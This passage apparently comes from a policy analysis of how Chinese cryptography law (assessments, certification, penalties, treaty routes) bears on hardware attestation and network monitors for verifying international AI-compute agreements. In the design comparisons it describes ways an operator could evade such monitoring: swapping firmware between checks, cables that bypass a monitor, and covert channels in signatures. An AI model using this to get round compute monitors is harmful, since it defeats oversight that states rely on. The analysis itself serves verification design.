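An operator might therefore prefer to open without foreign attestation and add it later. Industry standard GM/T 0132, the State Cryptography Administration's *Implementation guide for information system cryptography application* (2023), limits this option. It requires a running system to return to the planning stage after a major adjustment that needs a new plan, such as a change to the main hardware or cryptographic products that could create a high-risk problem. Installing a separate verification module in every server might well count as a major adjustment. Switching on a function that the GPUs already contain is less obviously one, though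 the operator would still have to describe it at the next annual assessment.

Under Article 14 of the Provisions, facilities already running on 1 August 2025 went straight to annual assessment, while those still under construction also needed an assessment before they began operating.

#### Who carries it out

The operator can hire an SCA-approved testing institution, or do the assessment itself if it has suitable equipment, internal rules and specialised staff. Its head of cryptography or network security must sign the report, and the operator must stamp it with its official seal and keep the records for at least six years. A large telecom company could probably meet these conditions.

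Every operator, including one that assesses itself, must file its assessment report with the SCA or the provincial cryptography department within 30 days. The department checks only that the paperwork is in order, but the SCA can also check a sample of the assessments, and an operator whose assessment fails that check must repeat it.

### The standard and the requirements nearest to attestation

The main standard is GB/T 39786-2021, which sets basic requirements for the use of cryptography in information systems. It has four technical layers: physical and environmental security, network and communication security, device and computing security, and application and data security. It also covers management rules, staff, construction and operation, and emergencies. A companion standard, GB/T 43206-2023, explains how to test each requirement.

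The requirements depend on the system's level. Each is a "shall" (应), a "should" (宜) or a "may" (可). No item in the template that Shanghai gives operators is called remote attestation, but several come close:

| Layer | Requirement | Strength | Possible role of attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and communication | Authenticating the parties to a connection | Shall | The verifier connects using a key in the report |
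| Network and communication | Authenticating devices that join the network | May | A server attests before it is admitted |
| Device and computing | Integrity and origin of important executable programs | Should | The report contains a digest of the software |
| Device and computing | Integrity of logs | Should | The chip signs a record of later events |
| Application and data | Non-repudiation, so that a sender cannot deny a message | Should | The signed report serves as evidence |

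The requirement on important programs is the closest match to attestation. According to the Shanghai guide, it is meant to prevent unauthorised changes to programs and the loading of counterfeit ones. Attestation alone prevents neither, because the chip would sign an accurate report about a counterfeit program. An operator could use attestation to meet the requirement by withholding data and decryption keys from any machine that fails the check.

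The guide suggests a simpler method, having a signature verification server or a cipher machine check the programs. Both are established types of Chinese product, and neither involves an outside verifier. A facility can therefore satisfy GB/T 39786 without remote attestation, so an operator could not easily argue that the standard requires a foreign scheme.

Shanghai is also strict about algorithms. Under its guide, operators should follow Chinese national and industry standards, but can ask the SCA for a security review where no standard exists. Digital signatures already have a standard, SM2, so an operator that wanted to use ECDSA might not qualify for this exception. A new protocol for reporting to an inspectorate would be more likely to qualify. Similarly, operators should use certified products for key management, and can ask for a review if they use anything else.

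### What assessors do on site

During the visit, assessors interview staff, read documents, inspect the equipment and its settings, and run tests, according to a process guide that the SCA published in December 2020. A committee of the Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research wrote the guide, and the SCA later issued an industry standard, GM/T 0116-2021, with the same title.

Assessors compare a certified product's certificate with what the operator has installed and then check the settings, without retesting the product. For an uncertified foreign chip, the operator would have to supply other evidence that the chip works and protects its key.

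Assessors capture network traffic, identify the algorithms and protocols in it, and check hash values and signatures. Where conditions allow, they also replay captured authentication data and alter data in transit to see whether the system detects either. A sound attestation scheme would pass both tests, because its nonce reveals replayed data and its signature reveals altered data. But the assessors' tools also test whether algorithms and certificate formats comply with Chinese rules, and they would flag an AMD chip's ECDSA signature and RSA certificates.

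Under the guide, assessors may reverse-engineer an application if they cannot observe its traffic with the cryptographic module it calls and the operator cannot provide source code or similar evidence. This could worry manufacturers. For attestation, it would most likely affect the software that requests reports from the chip or verifies them inside the data centre.

The operator must also hand over a complete equipment list, a network map, its cryptography plan and its maintenance records. Assessors sign a confidentiality agreement, and the operator's own technicians carry out any checks that involve logging in to a machine. A foreign inspectorate should still expect the assessors to learn how its verification equipment is connected and what it sends.

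Assessors would probably find the scheme even if an operator tried to exclude it by declaring in its plan that reports to an inspectorate serve none of the standard's requirements. They list key devices, generally those that handle core assets or manage keys, and check whether the cryptography in them uses algorithms that the national cryptography authority or the sector's regulator accepts. In an AI data centre, that list would include the servers that hold model weights.

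### The score and the verdict

Assessors score each object they test, such as a server, and combine the results into scores for each requirement, each layer and the whole system. The process guide provides for three verdicts:

- Conforming: the assessors found no problems, and the score is 100.
- Basically conforming: there are problems, but none creates a high risk, and the score reaches the pass mark.
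- Not conforming: a problem creates a high risk, or the score is below the pass mark.

The numbers are in a separate scoring rule (商用密码应用安全性评估量化评估规则), not in the guide. In 2026, a tender from the Shanghai Big Data Center still required assessors to apply this rule and a guideline on high-risk findings.

#### A worked example

By the usual account, the scoring rule has three criteria for each measure: whether it works in practice, whether its algorithm complies, and whether its key management is sound. The example below assumes values commonly associated with the rule's 2021 edition. A measure scores 1 if it meets all three criteria, 0.5 if either the algorithm or the key management fails, 0.25 if both fail, and 0 if it does not work in practice. The network layer is worth 20 of the 100 points, the device layer 10 and the application layer 30, and the pass mark is 60. For simplicity, the example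 gives all requirements within a layer equal weight. Later editions may use other values, so the result indicates the size of the effect but is not an official score.

Suppose a facility relies on attestation to meet the requirement on important programs. Shanghai's template has six requirements in the device layer, so this one is worth 10/6, or about 1.67 points.

| Measure | Works in practice | Algorithm complies | Key management sound | Score | Points |
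|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified module using SM2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.67 |
| Uncertified chip using SM2 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Uncertified foreign chip using ECDSA | Yes | No | No | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| No working measure | No | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A facility loses W × w × (1 − s) points on a requirement, where W is the number of points the layer is worth, w is the requirement's share of the layer, and s is the measure's score. For the foreign chip, the loss is 10 × 1/6 × 0.75 = 1.25 points, so a facility that would have scored 85 with the SM2 module scores 83.75 with the foreign chip.

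The facility loses more points if it relies on the same chip elsewhere. Using it to authenticate connections would deduct another 3 points, because the network layer has five requirements worth 4 points each. Using it for non-repudiation, one of eight requirements in the application layer, would deduct about 2.8 more, bringing the total loss to about 7 points. Even if ECDSA received no credit, the facility would lose only about 9.4 points.

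On these figures, a foreign attestation chip would lower a facility's score, but the facility would fail only if it was already close to the pass mark. The process guide also lets assessors consider whether a related measure makes up for a weakness, so the facility might lose no points on that requirement if a certified Chinese server also checked the programs.

#### High-risk findings

A facility with even one high-risk finding fails, whatever its score. To decide whether a problem is high-risk, assessors rate how likely an attacker is to exploit it and how valuable the affected asset is. They then combine the two ratings, using their own experience and the guideline, which the same committee published in December 2021. Several smaller risks can also add up to a high one.

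The guideline is usually understood to target broken or weak algorithms, such as MD5 and DES, and designs of unknown security. ECDSA on P-384 would not ordinarily fall in either group, although an assessor might reconsider if the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 turned out to affect it. An assessor could more easily object to the uncertified key management, arguing that a foreign manufacturer might hold a copy of the attestation key and that model weights are an asset of the highest value.

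That argument depends on how the facility uses the reports. If it releases model weights to any machine that attests successfully, someone with a copied key could forge a report and obtain the weights. If the reports go only to an inspectorate, a forged report deceives the inspectorate but exposes none of the facility's data, so an assessor would have much less reason to call this arrangement a high risk to the facility.

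#### Passing does not cure a breach

For CII, passing the assessment does not make the chip lawful. Article 19 of the Provisions lists three separate violations: using an uncertified product, using an unreviewed algorithm or key management mechanism, and not acting on a failed assessment. A facility could score 83.75, be rated "basically conforming" and still be committing the first two.

The assessment would also make the breach easy to discover, because the assessor records the foreign algorithm and the missing certificate in a report that the operator must then file with the cryptography authorities. An operator relying on the narrower reading of "use" would therefore need the SCA's confirmation before the assessment.

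### The draft standard of November 2026

GB/T 39786 applies to information systems in general. On 20 November 2026, the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee published a draft standard specifically for critical infrastructure and asked for public comment. The draft contains general, technical, management, security assurance and implementation requirements, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which drew on a report in the state-run Beijing Daily. Operators would use the standard to plan, build, run and evaluate their systems, and regulators and outside assessors would use it as a reference.

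The draft has no legal force yet, and the committee may change it after the comment period. Most of the committee's standards are recommended rather than mandatory, so this one would probably affect operators mainly through the assessment. The guide GM/T 0132 already allows for this, because it directs operators planning their cryptography to add any requirement from CII standards that GB/T 39786 lacks or sets at a lower level.

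Two details of the final text would matter most for attestation. The committee could change "should" to "shall" for the integrity and origin of important programs, which would make Chinese operators more interested in attestation in general but also make using a foreign algorithm for it more consequential. It could also define which cryptographic functions in a facility the requirements cover. The Provisions leave this open, so chip makers have a reason to raise it in their comments.

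ChinaTechNews also reported a reminder from Beijing's cyber police that the law already requires cryptography in critical infrastructure. The reminder did not cover foreign algorithms.

### Penalties on operators

The penalties for CII operators come from the Provisions and the Measures:

| Violation | First step | Fine on the operator | Fine on managers responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using uncertified products or unreviewed techniques; skipping an assessment; failing one and not reworking the system | Order to correct and warning | 100,000 to 1 million yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
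| Refusing or obstructing official supervision | Order to correct and warning | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Improperly influencing an assessment, withholding support for it or failing to file the result | Order to correct | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | 5,000 to 50,000 yuan |

For the violations in the first two rows, the authorities can fine an operator that refuses to correct the problem or whose case is otherwise serious. An operator that complies promptly would therefore normally receive only the order and the warning. In the most serious cases of obstruction, the authorities can also require the operator to suspend business until it corrects the problem.

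An operator that fails an assessment breaks the rules only if it then does not rework the facility. Opening a new facility that has not passed is also a violation. For a foreign attestation scheme, rework could mean replacing the chip, obtaining approval for its algorithm and key management, or switching attestation off. Switching it off is by far the cheapest option for the operator, but it would leave the inspectorate with no reports.

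The penalty for obstruction could conflict with an AI agreement. If inspectors had sealed a verification module to prevent the operator from tampering with it, and assessors asked to examine its settings, the operator might refuse in order to preserve the seal. It would need a legitimate reason, because the Provisions punish refusal "without justification" (无正当理由). An agreement that China had accepted might provide one, but a private contract with the inspectorate probably would not.

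### What is known of enforcement

The SCA ran pilot assessments from 2017, according to SESEC, six years before it issued the Measures. It does not appear to publish regular national figures for the number of systems assessed, the share that pass or the fines imposed, so it is hard to say how strictly assessors treat foreign algorithms in practice.

The Chinese authorities should know how many facilities have used foreign cryptography and still passed, because they receive regular reports on the assessments. Provincial departments report to the SCA every quarter. CII operators report to the department responsible for their sector by 31 January each year, and those departments report to the SCA, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security by 31 March. The first such reports under the Provisions were due in early 2026. A government negotiating an AI agreement could reasonably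 ask China for the number.

The SCA's November 2024 explanation of the draft Provisions is the closest thing to an official finding. In it, the SCA noted a few non-compliant systems and criticised bolt-on and patch-style retrofits that left the compliance and effectiveness of operators' cryptography in doubt. A verification module added to a finished data centre for an inspectorate could closely resemble such a retrofit, so its designers would do better to include it in the cryptography plan from the start.

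Facilities face oversight beyond the annual assessment. Article 17 of the Provisions requires the cryptography authorities and the sector departments to carry out regular inspections. Article 16 puts the SCA in charge of a national system for managing the operational security of cryptography in CII, and requires it to analyse threats with the Cyberspace Administration and the police. If that system collected data from individual facilities, the SCA might notice foreign attestation between assessments.

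Public funding may influence facilities more than fines do. Under the Shanghai guide, a finished project must pass the assessment to be accepted, and passing is also an important condition for approving its running costs. City bodies also pay for the assessments. The Shanghai Big Data Center's tender set aside 4.27 million yuan, or about $630,000, to assess the systems of one branch in 2026. A publicly funded data centre that failed because of a foreign attestation chip could lose far more in funding for its running costs than the Provisions' maximum fine.

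## Verification arrangements that could satisfy the law

An unchanged American attestation chip could pass a Chinese facility's annual assessment and still be unlawful in China. The parties to an AI agreement could change the hardware, the law or both so that the facility can lawfully attest to a foreign inspectorate.

### What the proposals require of the hardware

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven rely on inspectors at data centres. Four would use both verification mechanisms inside the chips and devices outside them. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

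An agreement would require more of a chip than cloud customers do today. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that sign a certificate for each workload, recording which code and data produced a result. The approved firmware would have to stay in place continuously, because an operator could otherwise replace it between checks.

The verifier might also have to rely on a chip that a rival state's companies designed or made. Baker and colleagues point out that an untrusted designer could compromise key generation or misuse its usual power to sign firmware. An SCA panel would have the same concerns about AMD's or NVIDIA's key management.

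*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security processor to AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure. For all parties to trust it, the design would have to be open source, auditable and resistant to tampering by states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme in which states would fit these devices to a significant share of their data-centre AI chips. At that scale, a permit for one facility would be of little use, and China would need a general legal basis for the devices.

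Some designs would be particularly hard to adapt to Chinese rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to put about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would check ECDSA signatures against public keys hardwired into read-only memory, so nobody could replace the algorithm or the keys after manufacture.

None of these works appears to examine China's cryptography rules. Ansari discusses sovereignty as a political objection to giving chip-producing states control over other countries' hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks at how to implement verification under American regulations and adds that the same methods could help monitor international agreements.

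Several 2026 proposals do not need a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The paper proposes this for security reasons, but the approach also has legal advantages in China.

The necessary equipment is at the pilot stage. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, by the American research institute MIRI, notes that two groups have built prototype network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. One of them, the engineering firm Amodo, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms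 and publishes both its failures and its successes.

### Four designs compared

The table assumes that the data centre is critical information infrastructure (CII), holds no state secrets and is not military.

| | Unchanged foreign chip | Report signed twice | SM module inspected by both sides | Inspectorate's own monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical review | Fails | SM signature passes; foreign signature doubtful | Algorithms pass; new protocol and key arrangements need review | Arguably not required, because the facility does not use the device |
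| Product certification | Fails | Possible for the SM functions | Passes once certified | Arguably not required |
| Import licence | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed if made in China | Needed only if the device mainly encrypts at high speed |
| National security review | Likely | Likely if the chip is foreign | Unlikely | No duty to file without a purchase, but the authorities can start one |
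| Application assessment | Loses some points; assessors record the breach | SM signature can earn full credit; assessors record the foreign one | Passes | May fall outside the assessed system |
| What the foreign verifier must trust | The manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to its Chinese owner | The same, unless it requires both signatures | A Chinese factory, subject to inspection | That all traffic passes the monitor |

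Each design also sends some information abroad, so the data-export rules apply to all four.

#### The foreign chip unchanged

If the chip were left unchanged, the parties would need a legal exemption or a facility with few cryptographic duties. American inspectors would at least know the manufacturer and could examine its factories and key storage. Inspectors from another country would have to trust an American company and its government.

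The inspected party would also control the building that houses the chip and could attack the chip physically. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Unmodified hardware therefore does not give the verifier strong evidence, even if China permits it.

#### One report with two signatures

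Suppose a chip holds two attestation keys, k₁ for ECDSA and k₂ for SM2. The manufacturer certifies the first under its own root, and a Chinese authority certifies the second under a Chinese root. An attestation would go as follows:

1. The foreign inspectorate and a Chinese verifier each send a 32-byte nonce, n₁ and n₂. Together they exactly fill the 64-byte field in AMD's current report.
2. When the software starts, the chip measures it with both SHA-384 and SM3. This gives two digests, m₁ and m₂.
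3. The chip forms a single report, R = ID ‖ Q₁ ‖ Q₂ ‖ m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ n₁ ‖ n₂, where ID is its identity and Q₁ and Q₂ are its two public keys.
4. It signs R twice: σ₁ = ECDSA(k₁, SHA-384(R)) and σ₂ = SM2(k₂, SM3(Z ‖ R)), where Z is the digest of the signer's identity and public key that SM2 requires.
5. The server sends R, both signatures and both certificate chains to both verifiers.

Each verifier would then run the usual checks. The inspectorate would use σ₁, m₁ and n₁ with the manufacturer's root, and the Chinese verifier would use σ₂, m₂ and n₂ with the Chinese root.

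Both signatures have to cover the same report. If the chip signed two separate reports, the operator could send the inspectorate a report from one server and the Chinese verifier a report from another. Including both public keys in R also prevents the operator from combining signatures from different machines.

The two signatures take up 160 bytes, which would fit in AMD's 512-byte signature field. The second measurement and the public keys would need more space in the signed part of the report, so AMD would have to change the report format.

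The SM2 signature strengthens the inspectorate's evidence only if the inspectorate requires both signatures. In that case, neither a manufacturer with a copy of k₁ nor a Chinese authority that certified a false SM2 key could forge a report alone. But malicious firmware that controlled both keys could make the chip sign a false measurement with both.

Separate chips would reduce that risk. The system CNCF described combines evidence from a security module and a processor's protected environment in one report, which independent certificate authorities can verify. But a separate module normally gets its measurements from the server's firmware, so it could sign a false measurement even when working correctly.

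Under Chinese law, the operator could rely on SM2 for all its own security and present ECDSA as an addition for the inspectorate. This supports the narrower reading of "used by" in the 2025 CII Provisions, but on the broader reading the ECDSA signature would still need technical review. A report signed with both algorithms would therefore need the SCA's written agreement in CII, though this would be a smaller concession than accepting a facility that depended on ECDSA alone.

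#### A Chinese module that both sides inspect

This design uses a separate module, certified in China, that measures the server's software and signs reports with SM2. Its algorithms are already acceptable to the SCA, and a Chinese manufacturer could certify it as a trusted cryptography module. The SCA would still have to review any new reporting protocol and the arrangements for creating keys under joint supervision.

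Baker and colleagues suggest ways for two states to vet a monitoring device. The design would be simple, open source and the same for all parties, who might develop it together. Each side could oversee manufacture, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. If a fraction p of the modules had been altered, a sample of k would contain at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1% of the modules had been altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered module about 95% of the time. Sampling helps only if the laboratory can recognise an altered module. If every module has the same hidden flaw, the sample will contain it, but the laboratory may have no clean module to compare it with.

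Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is more pessimistic and recommends that each side distrust every chip it did not make, even after inspection. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without adding any circuits, and that the change is nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

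A module that signs reports is much simpler than a GPU, so inspecting it might give useful assurance. But the state under inspection would have jurisdiction over the factory and the strongest motive to alter the chip. This design fits Chinese law best but requires the most trust from a foreign verifier.

#### A monitor owned by the inspectorate

The inspectorate could instead bring its own device and attach it to the data centre's cables. A passive optical splitter sends the device part of the light in a fibre. The device has no address on the facility's network and cannot send anything into it. It hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate, while the operator keeps the original data.

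Later, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random and asks the operator to supply the matching data to a sealed computing facility. The facility checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared work and reports only whether the result complies. According to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 3,200 random challenges would detect misreporting of 0.1% of the records with 96% confidence.

The Chinese side would not have to trust the monitor's chips. A second splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the monitor sent out, and the operator could recompute each hash to confirm that the monitor had sent nothing else. This check would address concerns about a backdoor far better than a manufacturer's denial would.

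Signatures could leak data, however. Each ECDSA or SM2 signature uses a random number, which an inspectorate that knew the monitor's private key could work out. A dishonest monitor could replace that number with up to 32 bytes of stolen data. Gustavus Simmons, an American cryptographer who worked on treaty verification, described this type of hidden channel in the 1980s. At one signature per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 1,000 years, but a single signature could leak an encryption key. The inspectorate could prevent this by sending unsigned hashes over a guarded cable, or by using a form of RSA that allows only one valid signature for each message.

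The legal argument for this design is that the inspectorate, not the facility, uses the cryptography. The facility buys nothing and does not depend on the monitor, so unplugging the monitor would not affect the facility's own security. Article 8 of the Law lets organisations use commercial cryptography to protect their own information. Regulators could reply that equipment inside a critical facility comes under that facility's rules, whoever owns it, so the inspectorate would still need written confirmation from the SCA.

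The argument is weaker for the gateway that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose, which sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites parts of each packet to remove hidden messages. The facility would depend on the gateway for its connections, and a fault could cut them off. A passive monitor is easier to justify legally but leaves an operator more ways to smuggle out results.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues would prefer to place their monitoring gateway after the facility has decrypted incoming traffic, where it would see customers' messages in plain text. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes recording encrypted traffic instead, which Chinese authorities would probably find much easier to accept.

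The foreign verifier could trust its own monitor but would need guards, cameras and inspections of the building to know that no cable bypassed it. The verifier would also need the sealed facility for checking the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly combines monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified, and estimates that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

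### Legal routes

Except perhaps for the inspectorate's monitor, every design that includes foreign cryptography needs some official act to be safely lawful in critical infrastructure. The authority able to grant it depends on where the obstacle comes from:

| Obstacle | Source | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Certification and technical review in CII | 2025 CII Provisions and 2023 Regulations | The three agencies that issued the Provisions, and the State Council for the Regulations |
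| National security review of purchases | Cryptography Law and the Cybersecurity Review Measures | The reviewers can clear a purchase; only the legislature can abolish the duty |
| Core or ordinary cryptography for state secrets | Cryptography Law | The legislature |
| Military systems | Central Military Commission's rules | The Commission |

#### Approval for a named use

The simplest route is for the SCA to grant a limited approval under the existing technical review. The approval would cover either ECDSA or a complete attestation protocol, and only for reports to a named inspectorate. Negotiators could ask for this without any change in the law.

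Approval would not certify the chip or settle the national security review. It would also expire, and the SCA could refuse to renew it. A state that had accepted limits on its own AI in return for Chinese attestation would want a more durable arrangement.

#### An exemption by regulation

The certification and review duties on CII operators come from the Regulations and the Provisions, so the government could exempt treaty verification from both without asking the legislature to amend the Law.

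Article 79 of the Legislation Law, as revised in 2023, allows the State Council to suspend parts of its own regulations for specific matters, within a set period and scope. The State Council could use this power to suspend Article 39 of the 2023 Regulations for equipment in listed data centres. The SCA, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security would also have to amend their joint Provisions, because Article 9 of those Provisions would otherwise still bind operators.

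A permanent exemption would be clearer, because Chinese operators could rely on a published rule instead of a letter. The State Council could create one by adding an article to the Regulations that permits cryptography used to verify an international agreement, subject to conditions set by the SCA. But the State Council could repeal the article just as easily, and neither the article nor a letter would cover systems that hold state secrets.

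#### A ratified treaty

Article 7 of China's 1990 treaty-procedure law requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to decide on the ratification of important treaties. These include political treaties and any treaty with provisions that differ from Chinese statutes. An agreement that allowed foreign attestation despite the Cryptography Law would differ from a Chinese statute, so it would need ratification even if it were not a political treaty.

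China's constitution does not establish how treaties rank against statutes. One common view is that a treaty's rank depends on which body approved it. The Standing Committee ratifies treaties and also passed the Cryptography Law, so on this view a ratified treaty would rank equally with the Law and could prevail as the later or more specific rule. A treaty approved only by the State Council would rank below the Law.

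*International Treaties in the Chinese Domestic Legal System* (Xue Hanqin and Jin Qian, 2009) is more cautious. It says that a treaty does not automatically become part of domestic law when China ratifies it, and that China often carries out its treaty obligations through specific legislation. An inspector from a provincial cryptography bureau might therefore keep applying the Provisions until a Chinese rule changed them.

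The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 does not resolve the question, because it does not make treaties superior to statutes. Article 30 commits China to fulfil its treaties in good faith and forbids treaties that contravene the constitution. Article 31 requires the state to take appropriate measures to implement treaties, but implementation must not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest.

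China's Civil Procedure Law gives treaties priority over its own provisions in cases with a foreign element, except where China has made a reservation. The Personal Information Protection Law allows transfers of personal information abroad under the conditions of a treaty. The Cryptography Law has no similar clause. It mentions China's international obligations only in Article 28, as a reason for export controls.

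The treaty itself should therefore require domestic legislation. When ratifying the treaty, the Standing Committee could add an article to the Cryptography Law giving the treaty priority. It could also use Article 16 of the Legislation Law to suspend particular provisions for a limited time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, offers a model for the wording. Its verification annex gives inspectors the right to use codes to communicate with their headquarters and makes their approved equipment inviolable. The host state may check at the border that the equipment matches the approved list. An AI treaty could apply the same approach to a list of monitors, algorithms and keys, though it would have to cover permanent installations as well as equipment inspectors carry in and out.

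### Arms-control precedents in China

#### Test-ban monitoring stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty assigns China 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory. Some stations detect earthquakes and explosions, and others detect low-frequency sound or radioactive particles. The treaty's preparatory commission in Vienna certified the first Chinese station, in Lanzhou, in December 2016.

Stations in the network sign their data so that the commission can detect changes. The standard format for continuous data was designed around DSA, an American federal signature algorithm from which ECDSA derives. The private key stays in equipment at the station, which the host country's staff operate, and the commission runs the authority that certifies the public keys.

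This is an encouraging precedent for an international root because it suggests that China can allow signed reports to be sent from its territory under certificates that neither it nor an American company controls. China has signed the test-ban treaty but not ratified it, so the government allowed this without putting the treaty above Chinese statutes.

The precedent is limited in two ways. The Lanzhou station was certified before the Cryptography Law and the CII Provisions existed, and it isn't clear whether the SCA examined the equipment. China would also gain less from forging the station's data than from forgery under an AI agreement, because stations in other countries would record a large explosion in China, whereas no outside instrument could show which program a Chinese GPU was running.

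#### Nuclear inspectors' equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects some Chinese civilian nuclear facilities under an agreement in force since 1989. As a nuclear-weapon state, China accepts these inspections voluntarily and chooses which facilities to offer.

The IAEA's current surveillance cameras sign and encrypt their images inside a sealed housing. The agency's electronic seals keep a protected record of each opening and closing. The agency owns this equipment and controls the keys, because a host state that held the keys could replace the images.

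An IAEA camera at a Chinese reactor would be the closest existing equivalent to the inspectorate's monitor. It would belong to an outside body, use that body's cryptography and operate inside a facility in the energy sector, where the authorities designate critical infrastructure. But it's unclear which models the agency uses in China or what conditions Chinese regulators attach to them. China would also have to accept a more intrusive device in an AI data centre, because a network monitor copies the facility's data, while a camera only records images of a room.

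### Restrictions on both sides

A reciprocal agreement would also put verification equipment in American data centres. If both countries used a Chinese SM module, China's export rules and American cryptographic standards could obstruct the module's use there.

#### Chinese export controls

China controls exports of some commercial cryptography through two systems, according to *Commercial Cryptography Export Compliance* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, February 2021). The Export Control Law covers listed products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Separate rules on technology trade restrict "cryptographic security technologies", which the government added to its catalogue in August 2020. In December 2024, China moved its dual-use controls to a unified list.

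Export controls could affect an inspection even if the module never left China, because the Export Control Law also applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual. A Chinese manufacturer that gave foreign inspectors the design of a listed security chip might therefore need an export licence.

According to Wu and colleagues, exporters without a required licence can be fined five to ten times their unlawful proceeds if these exceed 500,000 yuan. In serious cases, the authorities can revoke the company's right to export the item. Wu and colleagues advise foreign-owned companies to consider these rules before sharing cryptographic technology with their parent companies abroad.

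A slow attestation module might not be on the list, because its signing speed would fall below the threshold for cipher machines. The published SM algorithms cause less difficulty, because a foreign company can implement SM2 from public standards without obtaining anything from a Chinese supplier. An open-source module would avoid much of the problem if China approved publication of the design in advance.

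#### American federal standards

US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must use modules validated under FIPS 140, a NIST standard. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and NIST validates them jointly with Canada's cybersecurity agency. SM2, SM3 and SM4 are not approved algorithms. The National Security Agency sets stricter requirements for classified and other national security systems.

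An American agency therefore could not rely on a module that used only SM algorithms, just as a Chinese CII operator normally cannot rely on one that uses only ECDSA. The rule binds private American data centres only if they handle federal information or a contract requires compliance, so many commercial AI facilities could install the module.

NIST's guidance also lets a validated module include an unapproved algorithm if no security is claimed for it. An American agency might be able to protect its system with ECDSA and add an SM2 signature solely for a Chinese verifier. China's certification catalogue has no equally clear allowance for an extra foreign algorithm. American negotiators could offer to accept SM2 on these terms if China accepts ECDSA on the same terms.

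#### A Chinese chip with a Dutch certificate

Manufacturers have put Chinese chips through foreign security evaluation. The sec-certs database records five-year Dutch certificates for two secure chips from CEC Huada Electronic Design, a Chinese company, one issued in May 2024 and the other in May 2025. The laboratory SGS Brightsight evaluated both chips under Common Criteria, an international system for assessing security products.

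Both chips reached EAL6+, which is the second-highest of seven levels plus an additional requirement. At this level, evaluators study the design and source material, examine the security of the development process and try to break the chip with advanced attacks. The results suggest that Chinese law does not prevent a Chinese chip maker from giving a foreign laboratory deep access to a product.

The documents for the 2024 chip include security claims for RSA and elliptic-curve functions and also mention SM2. A single small chip can therefore contain both foreign and Chinese algorithms, which makes it more practical to sign a report with both.

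The certificates leave the SM algorithms out of scope, and they do not show that a chip has no backdoor. A Common Criteria evaluation relies on documents and samples from the developer, and it was not designed for cases where the developer's own government might order a hidden change. The chips are in the smart-card category and cannot by themselves establish what a GPU is running. A Dutch certificate also does not replace Chinese product certification or American FIPS validation, so a module used in both countries would need separate approval in each.
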